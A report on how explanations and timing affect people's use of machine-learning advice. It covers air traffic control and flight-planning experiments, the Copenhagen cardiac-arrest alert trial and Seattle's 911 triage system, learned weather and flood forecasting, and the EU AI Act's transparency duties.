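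An earlier project, MUFASA, shows that controllers may reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. According to Westin and colleagues, 16 controllers received disguised replays of their own earlier solutions, presented as a computer's advice. They accepted these more often than other advice and responded faster, but they still rejected some of them. A follow-up with 14 controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, examined three possible reasons, all unrelated to whether the advice is safe: controllers may be inconsistent, they may be biased against advice from a machine, or the display may present the solution in an unhelpful way.

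### How an early suggestion narrows the search

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots some bad advice to see whether they would catch it. The pilots had to choose new routes around storms. The advice came from an optimiser that searched for short routes and used no machine learning, but the pilots' position was much like that of a controller using a machine-learning tool.

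Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, and the program calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the program to find a route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The last ten had the same tools, but the program also suggested a route automatically at the start of each case.

In the first case, a flight from Portland towards Chicago, all the pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Those who had to sketch a route drew it one leg at a time, which made them zoom in on the point where the program's route passed close to the storm. Several then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and chose a wider detour. Most of the others looked at the program's route on the national map and decided it was fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the program's suggestion did no harm here.

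In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's automatic suggestion could have done harm. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms that might have merged.

| Number of pilots, out of ten | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: explored routes both north and south in detail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
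| First case: chose the program's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third case: explored more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third case: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, emphasises that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the numbers were small: four pilots instead of one. A gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time even if the designs made no difference. The evidence that suggestions narrowed the search in the first case is statistically much stronger.

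Nine of the ten pilots in the third case who received an automatic suggestion also explored an alternative, so they were not simply obeying the computer. Some found turbulence on the western route, rejected it for that reason alone, and returned to the suggestion without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A designer who tried to fix the problem by getting pilots to explore alternatives would have found that most already did.

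The experimenters also gave these pilots a kind of explanation, telling them that the program based its suggestion on "constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation". This was true and easy for a pilot to understand, but it left out the program's assumption that the forecast was certain, which a pilot needed to know to question the route.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* extends the research to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. It concludes that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. An explanation that arrives with the suggestion may therefore come too late to prevent that effect. EASA's timing objective covers when the explanation appears, but the timing of the recommendation may matter as much.

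Withholding suggestions has drawbacks too. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose to go south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the four had not looked at the winds. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north. Layton and colleagues suggest that a program could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them, or could warn when a route passes too close to a developing problem. They add that users might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

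*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) says the usual design pushes pilots to reason backward from a recommendation. The paper compares this with continuous support, in which the system helps with each stage of the pilot's own reasoning. For a controller, the system might mark the headings that lead to conflicts before proposing a turn. In MAHALO, the diagram and the proposal appeared together, so the experiment could not determine whether showing the diagram first would have worked better.

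### Transparency in other control rooms

Outside air traffic control, many experiments on transparency use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. It divides the information an operator might need into three levels:

1. What the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
2. Why it is doing this.
3. What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

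A heading line in MAHALO would belong to the first level, and the text about the intended separation would belong mostly to the second. The pilots in the San Antonio case lacked the third level.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people directing several unmanned vehicles. The software recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Participants chose better when they were shown more levels of information, and their workload and response time did not increase. This is better evidence for explanations than anything in MAHALO, because some of the advice was wrong. But people have good reason to check a tool that is wrong so often. Controllers would probably check less carefully if they had seen thousands of good recommendations and only a few bad ones.

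In 2022, Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. When people were responding to proposals or supervising automation, more information tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task, the type of system, and how well the designers had integrated the information into the main display. Skraaning and Jamieson likewise found, in simulator experiments with nuclear plant operators, that some forms of transparency helped and others did not.

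The MAHALO results are consistent with these mixed findings. MAHALO's displays did not raise workload significantly, but each run contained only one conflict, and software handled the routine tasks. A controller with several conflicts and pilots calling on the radio would have less time to read a text explanation. The experiments therefore do not show that explanations add no workload in a busy sector.

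### What the FAA's guidance covers

The FAA commissioned guidance on these tools from researchers who had worked on the problem for decades. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers decision-support tools for air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance of the FAA's equipment. Smith worked on the flight-planning experiments, and his co-author Nadine Sarter worked on the studies of cockpit automation. The project started in December 2022 with $913,453 in funding, according to a Transportation Research Board record.

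The guidance is for human-factors specialists, software developers, systems engineers and the managers who buy these systems. These people can still change when a recommendation appears or which data are shown with it. Once controllers have the finished tool, training may be the only remedy left. An earlier FAA handbook, *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019), covers developing decision-support tools and training people to use them.

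Smith and colleagues include three kinds of output: alerts, help with diagnosing faults, and recommended plans. Explanations serve a different purpose in each case. An alert about two converging aircraft should mainly direct the controller to something they can check on the radar. A technician diagnosing a faulty transmitter may have time to study the evidence for several possible causes. A recommended plan is the most likely of the three to narrow the user's search for options, so showing the alternatives may be more useful than justifying the first choice.

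Potential users seem to want information about a tool's weaknesses. Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos surveyed 34 experts, including controllers, airport specialists and software developers, for *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust*. The respondents wanted to know why a tool performs well or badly, and in which situations it is likely to perform badly. They thought explanations of false alarms would help, but they would rather have no false alarms. A survey can't show whether such explanations would improve their decisions.

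### What acceptance, trust and workload can show

Acceptance is easy to record, but it mixes good decisions with bad ones. Suppose that a tool gives 100 recommendations, five of which are dangerous. The numbers below are invented, but they show how an explanation could raise acceptance and reduce safety:

| Recommendations accepted | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, out of 95 | 85 | 91 |
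| Dangerous advice, out of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total, out of 100 | 86 | 96 |

Reporting only the last row would make the explanation look successful. The rarer the bad advice, the less it affects the total, so acceptance is least informative about tools that are good enough to put into service.

Ratings of trust have a similar weakness, because more trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles and found inconclusive evidence on whether explainability increases trust. They also found that telling people about a system's limitations and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance. Users therefore won't necessarily abandon a tool if they learn where it fails, but a study would still have to check whether they rejected the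 recommendations that were wrong.

Workload is worth measuring because a controller will not use an explanation that takes too long to read. But low workload or a fast response can also mean that the controller has stopped checking the advice. In MAHALO, Swedish controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in one of the conflicts. This would be a benefit if the advice was sound, but a danger if it repeated the controller's own bad habit.

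None of these measures shows that explanations help people catch bad advice. Testing that requires trials in which some recommendations are bad, like the trials medical researchers have run with clinicians. In air traffic control, the tool could propose a turn that resolves one conflict but sends the aircraft towards a third. A text stating that the turn will leave seven nautical miles between the first two aircraft would be true but make the advice look safe. A diagram covering all the nearby traffic would show the new heading in red. MAHALO used both kinds of display, but each of its scenarios contained only one conflict, so it did not test this difference.

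## Machine-learning alerts in emergency call centres

Air traffic controllers have tried explained advice mainly in simulators, but emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen received unexplained machine-learning advice during live calls in 2018 and 2019. The software flagged calls in which someone might be in cardiac arrest, meaning their heart had stopped pumping blood. A randomised trial found that the software recognised some arrests that dispatchers missed, but that showing dispatchers the alerts did not clearly change what they did. They may have seen no reason to believe an unexplained alert, but the result could have other causes.

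### From a phone call to an alert

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can send an ambulance and coach the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly chest compressions, until it arrives. Recognising an arrest over the phone is difficult. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists obstacles that earlier studies had found, including the caller's emotional state and agonal breathing, the gasps that can continue after the heart has stopped. A caller who hears gasps may say that the patient is breathing. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of arrests go unrecognised in the first call.

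The Copenhagen software uses only the audio of the call. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a neural network turns the speech into text, which a classifier uses to predict whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, explain that the software recalculates the probability every second from everything said so far. Once the probability passes a fixed threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore it. Dispatchers who accepted the alert had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

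The alert did not show which words had triggered it. Outside researchers could not inspect the model either, because its details were proprietary, as *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* points out.

Dispatchers had little time to read an explanation of the alert. On average, the alert came about 83 seconds into the call, and dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later. Most people need two or three seconds to read ten words, and a dispatcher would be reading them while listening to a frightened caller. The charts for the ventilator model took a minute or two to compute, so they would have come too late to help here. A few of the caller's own words, such as "won't wake up" and "snoring", might have been short enough.

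### The recordings and the trial

The developers first ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls. It flagged 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, about ten percentage points more than the dispatchers had recognised, and left 97.3% of the other calls unflagged, slightly fewer than the dispatchers had. This comparison showed that the model could catch arrests that dispatchers missed, but did not test whether dispatchers would act on its alerts.

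The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. All the dispatchers took part; about 70% were nurses and the rest were paramedics. Whenever the model flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, a computer randomly showed or hid the alert. Blomberg and colleagues used the Danish cardiac arrest register to identify which patients had been in arrest. Reviewers who did not know which alerts had been shown timed the dispatchers' responses from recordings.

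| Confirmed arrests that the model flagged | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 336 | 318 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 102 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 149 seconds | 151 seconds |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The model performed almost exactly as it had on the recordings. Across the 169,049 calls it processed, it flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. However, fewer than one in five of the model's alerts concerned a confirmed arrest, compared with more than half of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

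Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, but only a 2.7% increase in such journeys. The main comparison excluded false alerts, so it does not measure how often dispatchers acted on them.

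### Why the alert made little difference

Dispatchers may have had little room to improve. They recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial without seeing an alert, probably because arrests that software can recognise from a caller's words are also easier for people to recognise. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but an improvement that large was impossible from 90.5%. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. To have a good chance of detecting a gain as small as the one they observed, they would have needed about 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the alert had no effect. But the limited room for improvement cannot fully explain the result, because dispatchers still missed 22 arrests with the alert on their screens and could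 have recognised many of the others sooner.

On average, the alerts appeared before dispatchers recognised the arrest. The gap was 20 seconds when dispatchers could see the alert and 22 seconds when it was hidden. If dispatchers had usually acted on the alert as soon as they saw it, the 20-second gap should have been much shorter. The times varied widely, though, and in some calls the dispatcher probably recognised the arrest first. The researchers recorded the exact time of every alert, so a separate analysis of the calls in which the alert came first would show how much timing mattered.

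Distrust fits these figures better, and it was reasonable because most alerts were false. But Blomberg and colleagues don't report how much dispatchers trusted the alerts, and no group received alerts with explanations. Dispatchers may have ignored the alerts because no reasons were given or because most were wrong. An explanation might have helped with both problems. If the display quoted "not breathing" when the caller had said "now breathing", the dispatcher could dismiss that alert immediately and would have better grounds for acting on others.

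Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving the dispatchers more training. The lack of training may well have contributed to the result, but the trial did not compare dispatchers with more and less training. Training them simply to obey the alerts would also have sent out the extra ambulances. Each dispatcher handled both calls with the alert shown and calls with it hidden, so some may have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better without them, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

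The data therefore count against late timing as the main cause and show that a ceiling limited the trial, but they cannot separate distrust from lack of training. To separate them, a trial would need to vary independently whether the alert quotes the caller and whether the dispatcher has practised with true and false alerts. It would also need to count the false alerts that dispatchers acted on.

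### Dispatch systems in 2025 and 2026

No trial seems to have compared explained advice with unexplained advice. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and found only two randomised trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial. Eleven of the other studies developed models and tested them on past data, but none of these studies checked its model on independent data from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may support dispatchers' trust, but neither of the two trials compared advice with and without explanations.

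In the second trial, MADLAD, nurses faced a different decision, which was who among the patients they had already rated as low priority should get the first ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish sites at times when there were more patients waiting than ambulances available. Lee and colleagues report that nurses prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases with machine-learning risk scores and 62.5% without them. The result was barely significant, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, but it is still more encouraging than the Copenhagen result. A nurse comparing waiting patients has an obvious use for a risk score, and probably more time to consider it than a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

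Other studies have confirmed that software can recognise arrests faster than people. Lee and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which the software took a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers took 94. They also describe a later analysis of the Copenhagen model's errors, which found that the arrests the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers. An explanation attached to the alert cannot help with these calls, because no alert appears. A dispatcher who relies on the software might even take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

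Researchers are extending the approach to other conditions and newer models. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is an exploratory evaluation of a model for recognising strokes. The two studies of large language models in Lee and colleagues' review used scenarios or simulated calls. In one, GPT-4o Mini, now an old model, agreed with paramedics about which patient should come first in 76.5% of cases.

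Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are already using, piloting or evaluating AI, without waiting for better trials. The figure comes from a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications. Respondents thought centres should start by using AI for routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes a system from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen software. Since December 2023, the system has processed all of Seattle's 911 medical calls and shown dispatchers a pop-up message when a caller might be suitable for a nurse line instead of an immediate ambulance. Dispatchers make the decision and face no penalty for ignoring the message. In a 2024 news release, Corti credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse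 line, but the fire department later corrected the figure to 32%.

The increase suggests that dispatchers act on the messages, but it is not evidence that they divert the right callers. People sent to the nurse line can wait hours for an ambulance, and the fire department had no figures on whether the system improved outcomes. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but they did not. Callers were not told about the software. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* reports that in 2019 a city technology officer warned the department about bias and recommended that it plan to share details with the public, apparently with little effect. By September 2026, the city council was examining the system. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the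 loop’* (2026) reports that the fire chief acknowledged a gap in how the department tracks diverted calls.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, is trying a tool called Cora, which leaves more of the reasoning to the dispatcher. KIRO 7 reports that it logs notes and addresses and brings up guides and questions that suit the emergency. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* adds that a person still answers every emergency call. A suggested question such as "Is his chest rising regularly?" needs less justification than an alert, because the caller's answer gives the dispatcher new evidence. But poorly chosen questions could still steer the call in the wrong direction.

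### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, treats this kind of software as high-risk. Its Annex III lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. Aviation products come under the Act separately, through EASA's rules.

Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Copenhagen alert is unlikely to qualify, since it is meant to change what a dispatcher does. The supplier of a tool like Cora might argue that looking up reference material is only a preparatory task, although the choice of material can affect the decision.

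Three articles deal with information and explanation, each for a different recipient:

| Article | Who benefits | What they should get | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer, here the emergency service | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and how to interpret its output | Before use |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override it | During use |
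| 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Afterwards, on request |

The Copenhagen system could probably satisfy much of this without explaining its alerts. Under Article 13, the supplier would have to tell the emergency service how accurate the model is, for which the trial provides good figures. Article 13 also requires details of the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the supplier of a system with no such ability might have nothing to add. Under Article 14, dispatchers would need to know that most alerts are false and be free to ignore any alert.

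Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the risk that people will disregard correct alerts. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers were free to disregard the software, and they missed 22 cardiac arrests that it had correctly flagged. Article 26 helps a little, because it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. It also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, which Seattle did not do for its callers.

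### The timetable and the undefined terms

The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For Annex III systems, including emergency dispatch, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

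Article 86 may already apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Article 86 gives rights only over high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify them as high-risk are among those postponed. Until a court or regulator decides whether Article 86 applies, someone who asks an emergency service for an explanation before December 2027 cannot be sure of getting one.

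The Act also leaves its main terms open. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret and use its output appropriately, but sets no test of whether they can. Article 14 requires measures proportionate to the circumstances, without saying how quickly a person must be able to interpret an output or how many wrong outputs they should catch. For a dispatcher with 20 seconds, these omissions matter more than the general duty. The standards the EU is waiting for could supply such tests, for example by requiring trials with both true and false alerts.

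Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations", but it does not define this phrase or set a deadline. It also applies only when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output. If a dispatcher follows a prompt and sends a caller to a nurse line, the caller has a good claim to an explanation. But if a dispatcher ignores a correct alert and sends no ambulance, the emergency service could argue that the decision was not based on the output. The patient's family might then have no right under Article 86 to learn that the alert had appeared.

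## Learned weather and flood forecasts in disaster warning

Weather forecasters often have hours or days to judge a forecast, whereas emergency dispatchers have seconds to judge an alert. Forecasters can also compare several models and later check them against the observed weather. Since 2025, major forecasting centres have routinely used learned models alongside physics-based ones, and the learned models are often more accurate. Forecasters mostly want to know how well a learned model has performed and when it fails, but many also want to see the data behind a surprising forecast.

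### From observations to a public warning

Physics-based and learned weather models both start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A physics-based model then solves equations for how the atmosphere will change. A learned model applies relationships it found in decades of past weather, according to the US National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

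The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model called AIFS. One version, AIFS Single, produces one forecast at a time. The other, AIFS ENS, produces an ensemble, which is a set of 51 slightly different forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the public description of the current ensemble model, says that its developers trained it on global weather data from 1979 to 2022 and then on more recent data from ECMWF's own forecasting system. A forecast takes four steps:

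1. A physics-based system combines observations into an estimate of the atmosphere, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart.
2. The learned model uses two recent estimates to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead.
3. It uses that prediction to predict the next six hours, and continues until it reaches 15 days.
4. It repeats the process for each member of the ensemble.

According to ECMWF, this is more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

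If 15 of the 51 forecasts bring more than 100 millimetres of rain to a valley, the ensemble gives that outcome a probability of about 30%. Such probabilities are useful only if they match reality, which ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* identifies as a weakness of earlier learned models. ECMWF therefore trained the ensemble to minimise a score of this kind:

score = average distance between the forecasts and what happened − ½ × average distance between the forecasts

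The first term of the score penalises forecasts that miss. The second rewards variety among the forecasts, so 51 copies of the model's best guess would usually score worse than a realistic range. Over many forecasts, a model gets the best average score by giving each outcome its true probability.

A flood forecast needs another model, either physics-based or learned, to turn predicted rainfall into river levels. Errors in the rainfall forecast therefore carry over into the flood forecast.

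In the United States, National Weather Service forecasters compare the models with one another and with observations, and only they can issue official watches and warnings. Emergency managers, who plan evacuations and shelters, get most of their weather information from the service, according to Jolley's study of wildfire weather. The public receives the warnings and any evacuation orders.

Forecasters also publish written discussions of why they expect the weather to develop as predicted. An emergency manager may read in one that a front will stall over a valley. This is the forecaster's reasoning, and it may have little to do with how the weather model AIFS calculated the rain. *AFDBench* (2026) tested whether language models could write these discussions. Without special training, they wrote generic prose that did not reliably match the weather data. Further training raised one model's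 score for matching the data from 0.881 to 0.940, but even a discussion that matched the data perfectly would not show why the weather model predicted the rain.

### How accurate the models are

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found that AIFS Single was 12 to 24 hours ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model in the medium range. A 24-hour lead means that its six-day forecast is about as good as the physics-based model's five-day forecast. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) compared learned and physics-based ensembles of 50 forecasts each. The learned ensemble was better on most measures of the upper atmosphere. Its rain forecasts were better until about the eighth day but worse towards the end of the 15 days.

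The US National Hurricane Center first used learned models in its operational forecasting in 2025. One came from Google DeepMind, which had developed it in partnership with the center. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared its predictions of where Atlantic storms would go with other forecasts. The table gives average errors in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Number of forecasts | Google DeepMind | Official forecast | ECMWF physics model | US physics model (GFS) |
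|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 170 | 26 | 31 | 38 | 46 |
| 72 | 103 | 67 | 81 | 103 | 129 |
| 120 | 59 | 173 | 169 | 175 | 362 |

The comparison leaves out the first two of the season's 13 storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. But Google's model also did very well in the eastern Pacific, where its five-day error was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast. By early September 2026 it was again predicting storm tracks more accurately than the other public models, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

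In 2025, Google's model predicted hurricane wind speed about as well as the official forecasts did in the Atlantic, but less accurately in the eastern Pacific. ECMWF's learned model predicted tracks very well that season but had essentially no skill at predicting wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). An emergency manager who knew only that this model was "good at hurricanes" might prepare the right town for the wrong wind speeds.

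### Record-breaking weather

Several studies found that physics-based models predicted record-breaking extremes better than learned models did, which appeared to confirm the expectation that a model trained on past weather would fail when the weather breaks a record. These studies evaluated single forecasts, and *Beyond the record* (2026) argues that such tests will show learned models underpredicting large records whether or not they can predict unprecedented weather.

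Suppose a town's record temperature is 41 degrees, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 39 or 42. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39. If researchers later examine only the days that broke the record, they will find that this forecast was three degrees too low every time, even though the model's probabilities were correct. An ensemble could show the one-in-three chance of a record, and researchers could check whether a record followed about a third of such forecasts.

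*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for extreme heat over land. The learned models were more accurate in every region and at every lead time studied, even against statistically corrected physics-based forecasts. The learned models also missed fewer heat records, and their probabilities for extreme heat were closer to how often it occurred.

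This is strong evidence against the idea that learned models generally fail beyond the historical record. It leaves open whether they fail on unprecedented flash floods or hurricane winds, because a heatwave usually covers a large area, while the worst rain or wind may occur between two points on a 31-kilometre grid.

### What operators publish about faults

AIFS Single began operating in February 2025 and at first performed very well. It then started to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that the false rain kept appearing in the same places, including one in the English Fens. It usually amounted to one or two millimetres a day, but could reach 25.

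ECMWF's machine-learning weather model had learned a false link between soil moisture and rainfall. The fault appeared after an upgrade to the physics-based system changed the soil-moisture estimates that the learned model takes as input. ECMWF retrained the model with soil moisture counting for a hundredth as much as before, and introduced the corrected version in July 2025. Its engineers had to find the cause to repair the model, but forecasters needed only a notice to ignore isolated spots of predicted rain under clear skies.

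Another upgrade caused a similar problem in 2026, when ECMWF's tests showed that the first version of AIFS ENS performed worse with data from the new physics-based system. ECMWF therefore replaced both systems on the same day, 12 May, according to its *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*. A change in input data can make an unaltered learned model perform worse, so its earlier performance record may no longer apply.

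ECMWF publishes lists of known faults, which a forecaster could use as follows:

| Published fault | Possible response |
|---|---|
| AIFS Single underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones | Use other models for wind speed |
| AIFS Single smooths out small features | Expect higher local peaks of rain than it shows |
| AIFS ENS spreads its forecasts too widely on average | Check whether its probabilities of extremes are too high |
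| AIFS ENS can produce unphysical results beyond ten days, especially over high ground | Give little weight to odd features there |

The last two faults come from ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*. These lists are useful even without an explanation of the model's reasoning, as are the warnings EASA proposes for pilots.

The Hurricane Center publishes the errors of Google's model alongside those of its own forecasts. It also draws a cone around each official storm track. The cone is made of circles sized so that two-thirds of the center's forecast errors over the previous five years would fall inside them. For 2026, the Atlantic circle for three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles. Anyone can check the circles against later storms, but they are the same size for every storm in a basin, so they do not show when a particular storm is unusually hard to predict.

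### What forecasters and emergency managers ask for

AI2ES, a US research institute for trustworthy AI in weather and ocean science, has asked forecasters what they need to know before relying on a learned model. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Each forecaster looked at one of two experimental tools, one that predicted large hail and one that predicted the type of storm.

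Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 features as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning about a tool and once for using it at work. They then thought aloud while reading about the tool's technique, training, performance and developers. At least half rated these seven features essential for both purposes:

- comparing the tool's output with observations
- knowing how accurate it has been
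- knowing how its accuracy compares with that of other tools
- knowing how it fails
- knowing what its inputs are
- being able to interact with it
- seeing the inputs that produced a particular output

The last item shows that forecasters do want information about single forecasts. One saw a high chance of a rotating storm in an unexpected place and wanted to see the inputs there. But two other features did not reach half for either purpose: knowing how much weight each input has, and seeing which information the model treated as most important, for example on a heat map. One forecaster wanted to learn how the tool derived its probabilities in "preseason training", not necessarily on the day of a severe storm.

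The accuracy record made the tool seem more trustworthy to 14 of the 16 forecasters. One raised their rating from 2 to 8 out of 10 after reading all the material, but still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. The interviews recorded what forecasters said they wanted, but did not test whether these things improved their forecasts. Both tools used the output of physics-based models, so forecasters might want different things from a model that replaces physics-based ones.

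*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) added 13 interviews about coastal fog to the original 16. Some forecasters cared little about how developers had built a product and more about its accuracy. The researchers described the products as AI to some forecasters and as "new guidance" to others, and found that the AI label did not lower forecasters' opinions of the products.

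For *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), researchers held 16 online meetings and three in-person sessions with South Korea's meteorological research institute and other experts. They identified three needs: accuracy for each type of rainfall, confidence at each location, and the reasoning behind the output. Forecasters wanted the reasoning to show early signs of a growing storm so they could watch those places more closely. Hogsett, at the US Hurricane Center, likewise says forecasters need to understand why a model produced its result, and that researchers are still working on this.

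The evidence on emergency managers is less specific. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) drew on workshops with American managers and found most of them cautious, partly because of concerns about bias and "black box" systems. Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) describes emergency managers as both optimistic and sceptical. An objection to black boxes does not show what would resolve it, and a manager deciding on an evacuation may have different needs from the forecaster who advises them.

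### An evacuation decision

Suppose that a river may flood a district in 24 hours, and the forecast gives this a probability of 30%. Evacuating would cost $400,000. If the district floods with everyone still at home, the harm that an evacuation would have prevented comes to $2 million. On these figures alone, the manager should evacuate if:

probability of flood × preventable harm > cost of evacuating

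Here, 30% of $2 million is $600,000, so evacuation is the better choice. The two sides are equal at a probability of 20%.

This reasoning works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that floods follow about 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance. The table shows the total cost over 100 such forecasts if the model is calibrated, and if it exaggerates the risk:

| Policy | Floods follow 30 of the 100 forecasts | Floods follow 10 of the 100 forecasts |
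|---|---|---|
| Always evacuate | $40 million | $40 million |
| Never evacuate | $60 million | $20 million |

Accounting for the record of past forecasts therefore reverses the decision. An ensemble whose forecasts are too widely spread can exaggerate the risk in this way, because some of its members predict extremes that are less likely than they appear.

Now suppose that the display also attributes the forecast mainly to 90 millimetres of rain at a gauge upstream. The manager can do little with this, because heavy rain is a plausible cause of a flood whether the true probability is 30% or 10%. A forecaster, however, can compare the gauge with radar and nearby gauges. If they show only 20 millimetres, the gauge is probably faulty, and the forecaster can run the model again without it. If the new probability is 5%, the expected harm falls to $100,000 and the district's residents should stay.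 The explanation has then helped a great deal, because the forecaster used it to give the manager a more accurate probability.

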